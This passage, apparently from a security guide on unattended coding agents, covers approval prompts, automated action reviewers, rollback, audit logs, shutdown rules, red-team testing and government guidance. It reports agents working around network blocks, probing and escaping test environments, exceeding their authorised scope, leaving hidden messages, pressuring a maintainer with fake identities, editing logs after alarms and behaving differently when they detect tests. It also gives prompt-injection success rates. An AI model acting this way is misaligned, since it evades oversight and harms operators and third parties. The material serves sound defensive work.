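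Restrictions also raised the cost of the work by 16 to 167 per cent, depending on the agent. In two tasks examined more closely, nearly all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from source. Agents rarely gave up early. Runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 refusals, though nobody had told the agents about the limits and the refusals came without a reason.

Mirror-only access is the best choice for the example agent because it permits most package repairs and avoids a long list of allowed sites that could relay data. If the mirror lacks a package the agent needs, the refusal should include that reason, and the harness should let the agent stop and ask the platform team to add the package.

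## What takes the place of a person approving each action?

A person who approves each action can stop a command before it has any effect, knows what the work is for, and is responsible for the decision. An unattended agent needs a substitute for each of these, and the substitutes come from several different controls.

### How carefully people approve

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic published with the figure is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

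The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But the stakes were equally low throughout, which makes the decline harder to dismiss. The decline also fits research on habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 22 people who saw security warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. Activity in many areas fell with each repetition, and in most of them it fell about as fast for warnings as for ordinary screens.

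People heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study of 25 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. People seem to pay more attention when they are asked fewer, more informative questions.

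Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions casually. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others.

Approval prompts don't always give people enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

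### Fixed rules for dangerous commands

The simplest substitute is a list of commands that the harness always allows or always refuses. Such rules are fast and predictable, and they suit actions the agent should never take, such as overwriting a repository's history. But they check only the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine build command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, because it follows instructions in each project's build file.

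One study tested several defences on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool with hidden destructive behaviour. With no approval step, 71.6 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 69.6 per cent with CARE, a rule-based checker that refers unclear cases to a model.

People who set rules also have to decide which actions to allow before the agent attempts them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. The group that set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending and deleting blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who reviewed each action.

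The people who set the rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, then approved most of the requests. An "ask" rule is even less useful at night, when nobody is there to answer. The example agent's rules should therefore be "allow" or "never" wherever possible.

### Automated review of proposed actions

A second model can judge each action in place of a person. Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

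1. Fixed rules let through file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still objects, the harness blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try a safer approach.
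5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to a person. In an unattended run, it ends the process.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its actions. It also leaves out tool output, where hostile text usually enters.

Codex uses a reviewer only for actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 required going outside the sandbox, and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Limiting review in this way saves a lot of interruptions, but the reviewer never checks a harmful action that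 the sandbox permits. If the user turns approval requests off altogether, the reviewer has nothing to review (OpenAI, *Auto-review*), so a team should also check its settings.

The published error rates vary widely. The last four rows of the table come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested three products on deliberately ambiguous administrative tasks.

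| Test | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls |
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | As above |
| OpenAI, April: artificial cases of going too far | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests |
| Anthropic, August: the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not measured |
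| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues: Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues: all three, with the permitted scope written down | 8–26% | 2–3% |

Reviewers are good at recognising a dangerous command but poor at working out whether the user authorised it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the reviewer approved the action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in that study, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor any tool output had stated.

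The researchers then added to each request a sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and component. With that sentence, reviewers made far fewer errors of both kinds on the same actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with it, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a real team's instructions would be. The example agent has an advantage here because it does one kind of job, so the company can write its scope once and improve it after each mistake.

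Using a stronger model as the reviewer is a less dependable remedy. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful reviewers do better, but Yang and colleagues found that a stronger reviewer did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Automated reviewers can also be misled, and OpenAI does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

Even so, automated review works better than review by a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. The result might differ for someone who sees few prompts. In Ting Yan's study, people who approved 18 actions one at a time blocked slightly more than an automated reviewer did, though the difference may be due to chance. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

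### Undoing an action instead of approving it

If the company can undo an action completely, nobody needs to approve it first. Boyang Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrowed the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect in full or not at all. The prototype handles each command as follows:

1. It refuses commands on a list of destructive ones, and runs commands on a list of harmless ones immediately.
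2. For anything else, it copies the project folder and then runs the command.
3. If the command reports an error, it restores the copy.
4. If the command reports success, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

The test used ten scenarios, a project of about 250 megabytes and a very small language model. The prototype blocked all 20 destructive commands and restored the folder after all 20 failures. With 20 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds with the prototype, up from 4.69. The extra 1.82 seconds is about 39 per cent of the original time, though the paper reports it as a 14.5 per cent overhead. Copying the folder accounts for most of the extra time, so a larger project would take longer.

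The main weakness is in the third step. A command that deletes the wrong files usually reports success, so the prototype would keep the deletions. The prototype is useful against commands that fail partway through, but it doesn't address an agent that successfully runs the wrong command.

Caper, the system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, judges what a command did:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command with the network off, holding back the output.
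2. It condenses a record of the command's system calls into a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
3. A separate model compares the report with the user's task.
4. Caper either keeps the result or restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With Caper, 7.8 per cent of the 102 tasks with hidden harm ended in harm, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with six other systems. Caper blocked 1 per cent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, while the same reviewing model without the report blocked 61.8 per cent because it could not tell the two versions apart. The snapshot adds about half a second to an allowed command, and the model's decision adds about three seconds. Together, they would add roughly 18 minutes to a repair with 300 commands.

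The example agent can get much of this benefit with less effort, because deleting its microVM undoes every change made inside it. Caper would mainly help by saving a half-finished repair from one bad command.

### What a rollback cannot reach

A rollback restores only the systems the company controls. Once an email has reached someone's mailbox, restoring the sender's disk doesn't remove it. If the agent leaks a password, the company can cancel it to prevent further use, but that doesn't undo anything a thief has already done with it. Leaked source code can't be cancelled. Caper therefore keeps the network off while a command runs, and reports attempted connections before any data leaves.

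For some outside effects, a second action can repair most of the damage. Boyang Yan proposes these "compensating transactions" as future work, with the example of an agent that rents a server, fails a later check and has to shut the server down. This requires a list of counteractions prepared in advance and permission to carry them out. A separate program should hold that permission, because an agent that can shut down any server could do more damage than one that can only rent them.

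A reversible action can also become irreversible. A developer can revert a merged change in a minute, but the release pipeline may already have deployed it to customers. A deleted file can be recovered only if there is a backup that the agent couldn't also delete. Claude Code's reviewer now checks whether the repository contains unsaved work before running a command that could discard it.

### Which of the example agent's actions should wait

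The company can sort the agent's actions by how fully it could undo them and who else they would affect in the meantime. "Run and log" means a program outside the microVM records the action and how to reverse it, and someone checks a sample later.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository, edit files and run tests in the microVM | Run freely | Deleting the microVM undoes all of it |
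| Install an approved package | Run and log | The code stays in the microVM, but if the package later proves malicious, the company must know which runs used it |
| Put changes on the agent's own branch | Run and log | The branch is easy to delete, though a colleague may already have copied it |
| Open a pull request | Run and log, after fixed checks for secrets | Anyone can close it, but nobody can make people forget what it said |
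| Merge a change | Hold for a person | It can reach customers before anyone reverts it |
| Add a package to the mirror | Hold for a person | Every later run could install it |
| Delete a branch or cache that the run did not create | Hold for a person | It may be the only copy, and others may depend on it |
| Reply to a stranger or send an email | Hold for a person | Nobody can recall it |

Opening a pull request is the hardest action to classify. In a public repository it publishes text, which would normally be a reason to hold it. But the agent can read only one repository and has almost no secrets, so there is little sensitive information for the fixed checks to miss. If the company later gave the agent access to a private repository too, this row should change to "hold".

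When an action has to wait, the harness should save the request and end the run. If nobody answers within a day or so, the request should expire. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. For the example agent, the request could show which branch would be deleted, when someone last used it and whether a backup exists.

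### Limits on money, time and changes

A budget limits how much an agent can do before a person checks on it, whatever the agent's reasons. It works well against endless loops and floods of requests. A time limit also gives a stuck agent less opportunity to look for a way around its restrictions. But a budget can't stop a single bad command, because the command may take a second and cost nothing.

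The limits have to apply to the whole system as well as to each run. If the company allowed $5 of model use per run, 5,000 runs a month could cost $25,000. The proxy that holds the key for calling the model is a good place to enforce both caps, since the agent can't change it. When a run reaches its time limit, the harness should delete the microVM, because stopping only the agent might leave its programs running.

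A limit on pull requests protects reviewers from overload. Even if one run in five produced a pull request, the company would have 1,000 a month, or nearly 50 each working day. People who read that many may start approving them as casually as they approve prompts. The company could refuse to start new repairs while more than, say, 20 pull requests are waiting.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

Logs provide the accountability that came from a person approving each action, but few teams seem to use them for this. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey log or audit their agents' actions.

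The agent's own summary is a poor record. The harness, the network gateway and the package mirror should each write down what they saw, and send it to storage where they can add entries but not change or delete them. For extra protection, each entry can include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry's hash and the new text:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

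If someone edits an old entry, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole store could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system.

A log can help prevent harm only if a person reads it or a program searches it and raises an alert. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another for weeks before anyone understood what they meant.

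### Automatic shutdown and live monitoring

Shutdown rules have to allow for the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a repair takes 300 actions and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of them, the rate in Anthropic's March test. The chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent, so ending the run at the first block would stop most such repairs before they finished.

Waiting for three blocks in a row before ending a run gives the agent more chances to get a dangerous action through. If the reviewer misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and the agent makes three attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which real ones wouldn't be, since a reviewer that blocks an action once will probably block a similar one. Still, the example agent's run should end at once if the agent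 tries to leave its sandbox or use someone else's credentials, and after three blocks for anything else.

Anthropic adopted the stricter kind of rule for its own tests after the incidents of 2026. Before then, it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also put a modified version, designed so that training would not reward a model for evading it, into its higher-risk training environments.

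Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor every run continuously, give the monitor the written scope of the exercise, and stop the run if the model exceeds that scope. Testers should also confirm beforehand that each task is solvable. The company could similarly check that the mirror and the repository are working before it starts a repair.

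These monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, whereas auto mode deliberately hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer. Reasoning can reveal a harmful plan while each action still looks harmless, but it can also mislead the monitor, as it did with Mythos 5. For the example agent, it is safer for one reviewer to see only the actions and be able to block them, while a second monitor reads the reasoning. The second monitor could stop a run but could not overrule a block.

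## How can the threat model and its defences be tested?

Testing the example agent means answering three separate questions. If a team plants an instruction in an issue and the agent ignores it, the team has learned something about the model but nothing about the sandbox, because the agent never tried anything the sandbox should block.

| Question | What the team does | What counts as a failure |
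|---|---|---|
| Does the agent obey planted instructions? | Hides harmless instructions in copies of real issues and logs, and runs the agent many times | The agent attempts the planted action, even if something blocks it |
| Do the enforced limits hold? | Replaces the model with a script that attempts everything the limits should prevent | Any attempt succeeds |
| Do staff notice and respond? | Sets off a real alert without warning the people on call | Nobody stops the run within the agreed time |

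The answers can differ within a single event. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a model that tried to get into the test infrastructure of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) while working on a task that a set-up mistake had made unsolvable. The model behaved badly, but its attempt set off an alert. AISI thinks the attempt might have worked against less secure infrastructure.

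### Planted instructions

CAISI's *Technical Blog* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, describes an influential early test from January 2025. The test attacked an agent that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the hardest models to hijack. It used AgentDojo, where each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a planted one, and an attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task.

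The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks. On the tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack scenarios, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's job.

That model is long out of date, so the 81 per cent figure should not be applied to current agents. The rise from 11 per cent still shows how little a test with familiar attacks can reveal about new ones.

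CAISI also found that an average can hide the most important results. Five planted tasks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and could lead to many other attacks. Stealing and deleting large files worked less often but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email. The company should therefore record separate rates for leaking code, weakening a test and running a stranger's program.

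In a public contest about a year later, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, some of them running as coding agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so a company can't assume the most capable model is the safest.

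Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that tests a resistant model with attacks collected from weaker models will probably underestimate how vulnerable the model is.

For current coding agents, the most relevant figures are still those for Claude Code's automated check. Anthropic had no successes in 720 attempts to get past it, while Rehberger had an 80 per cent success rate a few weeks later. When a vendor publishes a low rate, the company should find out which defences were on, how many times the testers tried each scenario, and whether they could change their attacks after a failure.

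### Repeated attempts and clean results

An attacker who can open issues for free can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | After 25 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
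| 10% | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When CAISI tried each of its five planted tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had a 57 per cent chance each time, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. Some attacks must therefore have had a very low chance on each attempt, while others nearly always worked. The formula needs a separate *p* for each scenario, because applying it to the average can exaggerate the risk from some attacks and understate how reliably others work.

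A clean test result only puts an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing 300 tests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so 300 clean tests rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. At that confidence level, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

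At 5,000 runs a month, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 50 failures. To lower the upper limit to one failure a month, the company would need about 15,000 tests with no failures. This is one reason to put more effort into limiting the damage a failure can do than into proving that failures are rare.

The figure of 50 applies to failures that could happen in any run, such as deleting the wrong cache. Planted instructions can work only in runs where the agent reads them. If the agent read them in one run in 500, as in the earlier yearly estimate, that would be ten runs a month, and a 1 per cent failure rate would produce about one hijacking every ten months.

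By the same approximation, Anthropic's 720 attempts with no successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Running the same attacks another 10,000 times would have lowered the limit but would not have revealed Rehberger's attack.

### Enforced limits

The company can test most enforced limits without running the model. It can turn each row of its assume-compromise table into a short script that runs inside the microVM with the agent's access. Each script attempts an action that the limits should block, such as reading the production token, contacting an unlisted address, writing to another branch or using the run's token after it should have expired.

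The script should also try actions the agent is allowed to take, such as downloading an approved package. Otherwise a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass the test.

A single clean result is stronger evidence in a test of the gateway than in a test of the model, because a gateway with the same rules should give the same response to the same request. The main exception is an attack that exploits the gap between checking a file and using it. Such an attack depends on timing and might work once in thousands of attempts, so the script should repeat it many times.

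When one defence blocks an action, the script never reaches the next, so the company should switch off one layer at a time in a copy of the system and test whether the others still work. For example, it could let the script through the gateway's rules to check that the package mirror has no route to the internet. OpenAI would have benefited from such a test before its agents found the weakness.

This test shouldn't include limits written only in the prompt. In a UK evaluation that began in July 2026, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. According to OpenAI, AISI still identified 19 events in which models went beyond that scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Anthropic's replays of its own incidents showed that clear instructions can reduce such behaviour, but a company has to measure that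 reduction by observing how its agents behave.

Scripts find only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for. To find others, the company can hire human testers or give a capable model the agent's starting access and ask it to escape. Testing with a model needs its own containment, given what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends threat modelling, limited permissions and short-lived credentials for such tests. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

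### Whether staff notice and respond

As AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and then triggering an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. A drill has to cover both steps. For the example agent, it could work like this:

1. Without telling the people on call, the security lead starts a run in which a script tries to contact an unlisted address and use a decoy credential that opens nothing.
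2. The security lead notes when the alert arrives, when someone reads it and when that person stops the run.
3. An engineer checks that the run's token no longer works and that any pipelines or jobs it started have stopped too.
4. The person on call uses the logs, without the agent's own summary, to work out what happened. The security lead compares this account with the script.

The company should count the drill as a success only if the run ends. OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June, yet they would have passed a drill that measured only whether alerts arrived.

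The agent's speed also matters. If it makes a repair with 300 actions in 20 minutes, it averages 15 a minute. A person who takes ten minutes to respond, which would be fast at night, gives the agent time for 150 more actions. The drill may therefore persuade the company to let software stop the run first and have a person decide whether to restart it.

The Australian guidance also recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It covers test environments rather than agents in production, but an agent that repairs builds every night needs the same rehearsal.

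The security lead could also test reviewers by occasionally submitting a pull request with a known flaw under the agent's name, while making sure that nobody can merge it by accident. If reviewers keep approving such changes, the threat model's assumption that a competent person reads each one is false.

### When the agent suspects a test

OpenAI reports that its newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

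This undermines the calculation for clean results, which assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, and that this happens in half of the 300 tests. Only the other 150 then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate doubles to 2 per cent, or 100 failures a month. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent of the tests, only 30 tests are useful and the limit rises to almost 10 per cent.

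Nobody can reliably count the tests that a model didn't suspect were tests, since it may suspect one without writing that down. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, as it may have done in Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises, so a company can't correct for it just by raising the measured rate of bad behaviour.

The company can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying its own failed builds in the usual microVM with one planted instruction added. The tools should return the same kind of errors and delays as in normal work. The company can also compare test results with production records. If the agent never probes its sandbox in tests but the gateway logs refused requests every week in production, the tests are probably missing something.

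This problem affects tests of enforced limits much less. A gateway refuses an unlisted address whether or not the model treats the address as real, and a scripted attack runs the same way during a test. The problem returns if a model plays the attacker, because it might hold back when there are signs of a test. Its successes are still good evidence of a hole, whatever led the model to use it, but its failures are weaker evidence that no hole exists.

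The tested system may differ from the one in use, so the company should run its scripts with the production configuration and repeat them after every change.

### Why a threat model expires

A threat model can become wrong even if nobody changes the system it describes, because it includes assumptions about how much skill and money an attack requires. AISI published an example on 1 December 2026.

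AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers did threat modelling and did not plant any way in.

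EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve only about one time in 20.

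Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out the conditions:

- The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI responded to alerts.
- Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The software had no patches from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small, with no cloud identity services and no real users.
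- The models had one narrow goal, which was to recover an administrator's credential.
- A router misconfiguration let them reach internal services without first compromising the outer machines.

Several of these conditions favoured the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and alert defenders might have noticed something in that time. The result is a poor estimate of how often the public version would break into a real company. It is much better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same network. The router fault is also a useful warning, because the designers had missed it despite threat modelling and an outside review.

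The median run cost $168. If a threat model lists an attack as rare because it would take a specialist team weeks, that rating needs review. For the example agent, this includes the row in which it breaks into a service to get a file, because the agent may now have the skill to do so.

Reassuring results can go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in an earlier test, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges the security company classed as hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. A company that concluded from this that hardened networks were still out of reach would have had to revise that view in December, after an AI model hacked one in a test. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

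A model can change even if its name stays the same. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's easier networks, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that increase could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done.

The company should therefore agree in advance which events will reopen its threat model.

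| Event | What may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, even under the same name | Measured obedience to planted text, and assumptions about the agent's skill | Repeat the behaviour tests and let the new model attack a contained copy of the system |
| New tool or plug-in | The list of boundaries | Plant instructions in its results and test its network access |
| New credential or wider token | The blast radius | Redo the assume-compromise table |
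| Change to the sandbox, mirror or gateway | The enforced limits | Rerun every script |
| Near miss, or an alert nobody can explain | Whichever assumption nearly failed | Recreate the event safely and repeat the staff drill |
| Sharp rise in the number of pull requests | Careful review | Submit a change with a known flaw |
| Published jump in attack capability | Ratings based on an attacker's skill or budget | Rate the "rare" threats again |

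Monitors should also be retested with each new model version, because a monitor that caught the previous model's bad behaviour may miss the same behaviour in its successor. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Reviews on a fixed schedule can catch changes that nobody noticed at the time. AISI cites results implying that AI performance on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, performance would grow about sevenfold in a year, so a yearly review would be too slow. A review every three months seems reasonable for the example agent, with an immediate review after any event in the table.

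Some events should stop the agent until the review is finished. AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents took action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs evaluations before resuming most of them around the start of October. The example company could pause its agent far more easily, since developers can repair failed builds by hand for a few days.

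## What have governments and standards bodies published?

Governments published a lot of advice on AI agents in 2026, and the example company can take much of its threat model from that advice. All of it is voluntary, and some is still in draft. It is generally more useful as a list of controls than as a guide to which threats matter to a particular company.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The broadest document comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), one of the partners, announced on 1 May. It addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for people who develop, sell and operate agents. It sorts the risks into five groups:

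- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** Systems are poorly separated, or a permission check happens only once, at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** An agent takes a harmful shortcut, misleads people or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structure:** A failure spreads through connected agents, tools and suppliers.
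- **Accountability:** Nobody can work out what caused an action or who is responsible for it.

These groups can help a team think of threats but are less useful for sorting them. The behaviour group includes both an agent that obeys hostile text and one that disables security updates because its goal is to keep a server running. A team would fix the first problem by controlling what the agent reads and the second by limiting what it can switch off.

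Some threats also fit more than one group. In one scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. ASD's ACSC and its partners class this as a behaviour risk, though tighter privileges would prevent it.

The guidance advises organisations to model threats before deployment, using OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS, but warns that existing frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents. It also suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system instead of individual faults. For the example agent, a team might ask when a normally safe action, such as clearing a cache, would be unsafe. That question applies even without an attacker, so STPA may be better than OWASP's lists or ATLAS at finding actions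 the agent could take without being instructed to.

The strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), repeats this and adds that organisations should proceed "cautiously". Neither edition sets a threshold for low risk. The example agent would clearly fail any reasonable test in its original setup, where it could access a production token. Once the company has removed the token and isolated each run, the same work is arguably low-risk, though a bad repair can still reach customers if a reviewer misses it.

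The agencies advise caution because they consider security practices, testing methods and standards immature. This advice may already be out of step with practice, since the guidance acknowledges that agents operate in critical infrastructure and defence. However, the attack on Hugging Face two months later supports the agencies' caution.

The advice on human approval is harder to apply to unattended work. It recommends approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending traffic out of the network. If the company required approval for every download, the agent couldn't install packages at night. A package mirror with no internet route mostly avoids this problem, because the agent's requests stay inside the company's network and a person approves each package when it enters the mirror.

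The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The company's table of actions to run, log or hold meets that condition. A separate reviewing model, like the one in Claude Code, is a borderline case if it determines which actions reach a person.

### UK advice for autonomous agents

The UK's NCSC helped write the Five Eyes guidance and published its own shorter advice in May. In that advice, the NCSC recommended threat modelling and told organisations to plan for loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

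The NCSC published more detailed advice on 20 August, after several AI systems had taken actions that nobody had approved. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the UK accountancy body ICAEW, describes some of AISI's findings. Agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who caught the attempt. After alarms went off, agents edited records of their earlier activity to make it look harmless.

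The August advice is a blog post, which the NCSC will replace with formal guidance. It is for organisations of all sizes that build environments for agents with significant autonomy. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC advises these organisations to threat-model an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services, then use the results to choose further controls.

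Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, before deployment, an organisation should write down which activities are in scope, which are not, and which "red lines" the agent must never cross. It should also consider which systems the agent can reach, both directly and indirectly. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet indirectly.

The NCSC also distinguishes three kinds of oversight, in which a person approves actions beforehand, watches and intervenes, or does not review the work at all. The example agent combines the first and third, because it runs without review but a person approves the merge.

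Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists five things to consider when drawing the boundary around an agent:

- the computer or enclosure that runs its code
- its network connections
- the changes it can make on its own machine
- the accounts and keys available to it
- the data it can read

A team could copy this list into its diagram. The list covers only what an agent can reach during a run, so the team would also have to trace what happens later to the files the agent leaves behind.

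For network access, the NCSC sets out four levels:

| Level | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which also contains the model |

A similar scale for computing runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware. The NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, with several layers of isolation because an agent may find a flaw in one layer. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool are off by default, so a company that runs either tool unattended would have to turn the sandbox on or provide its own to follow this advice.

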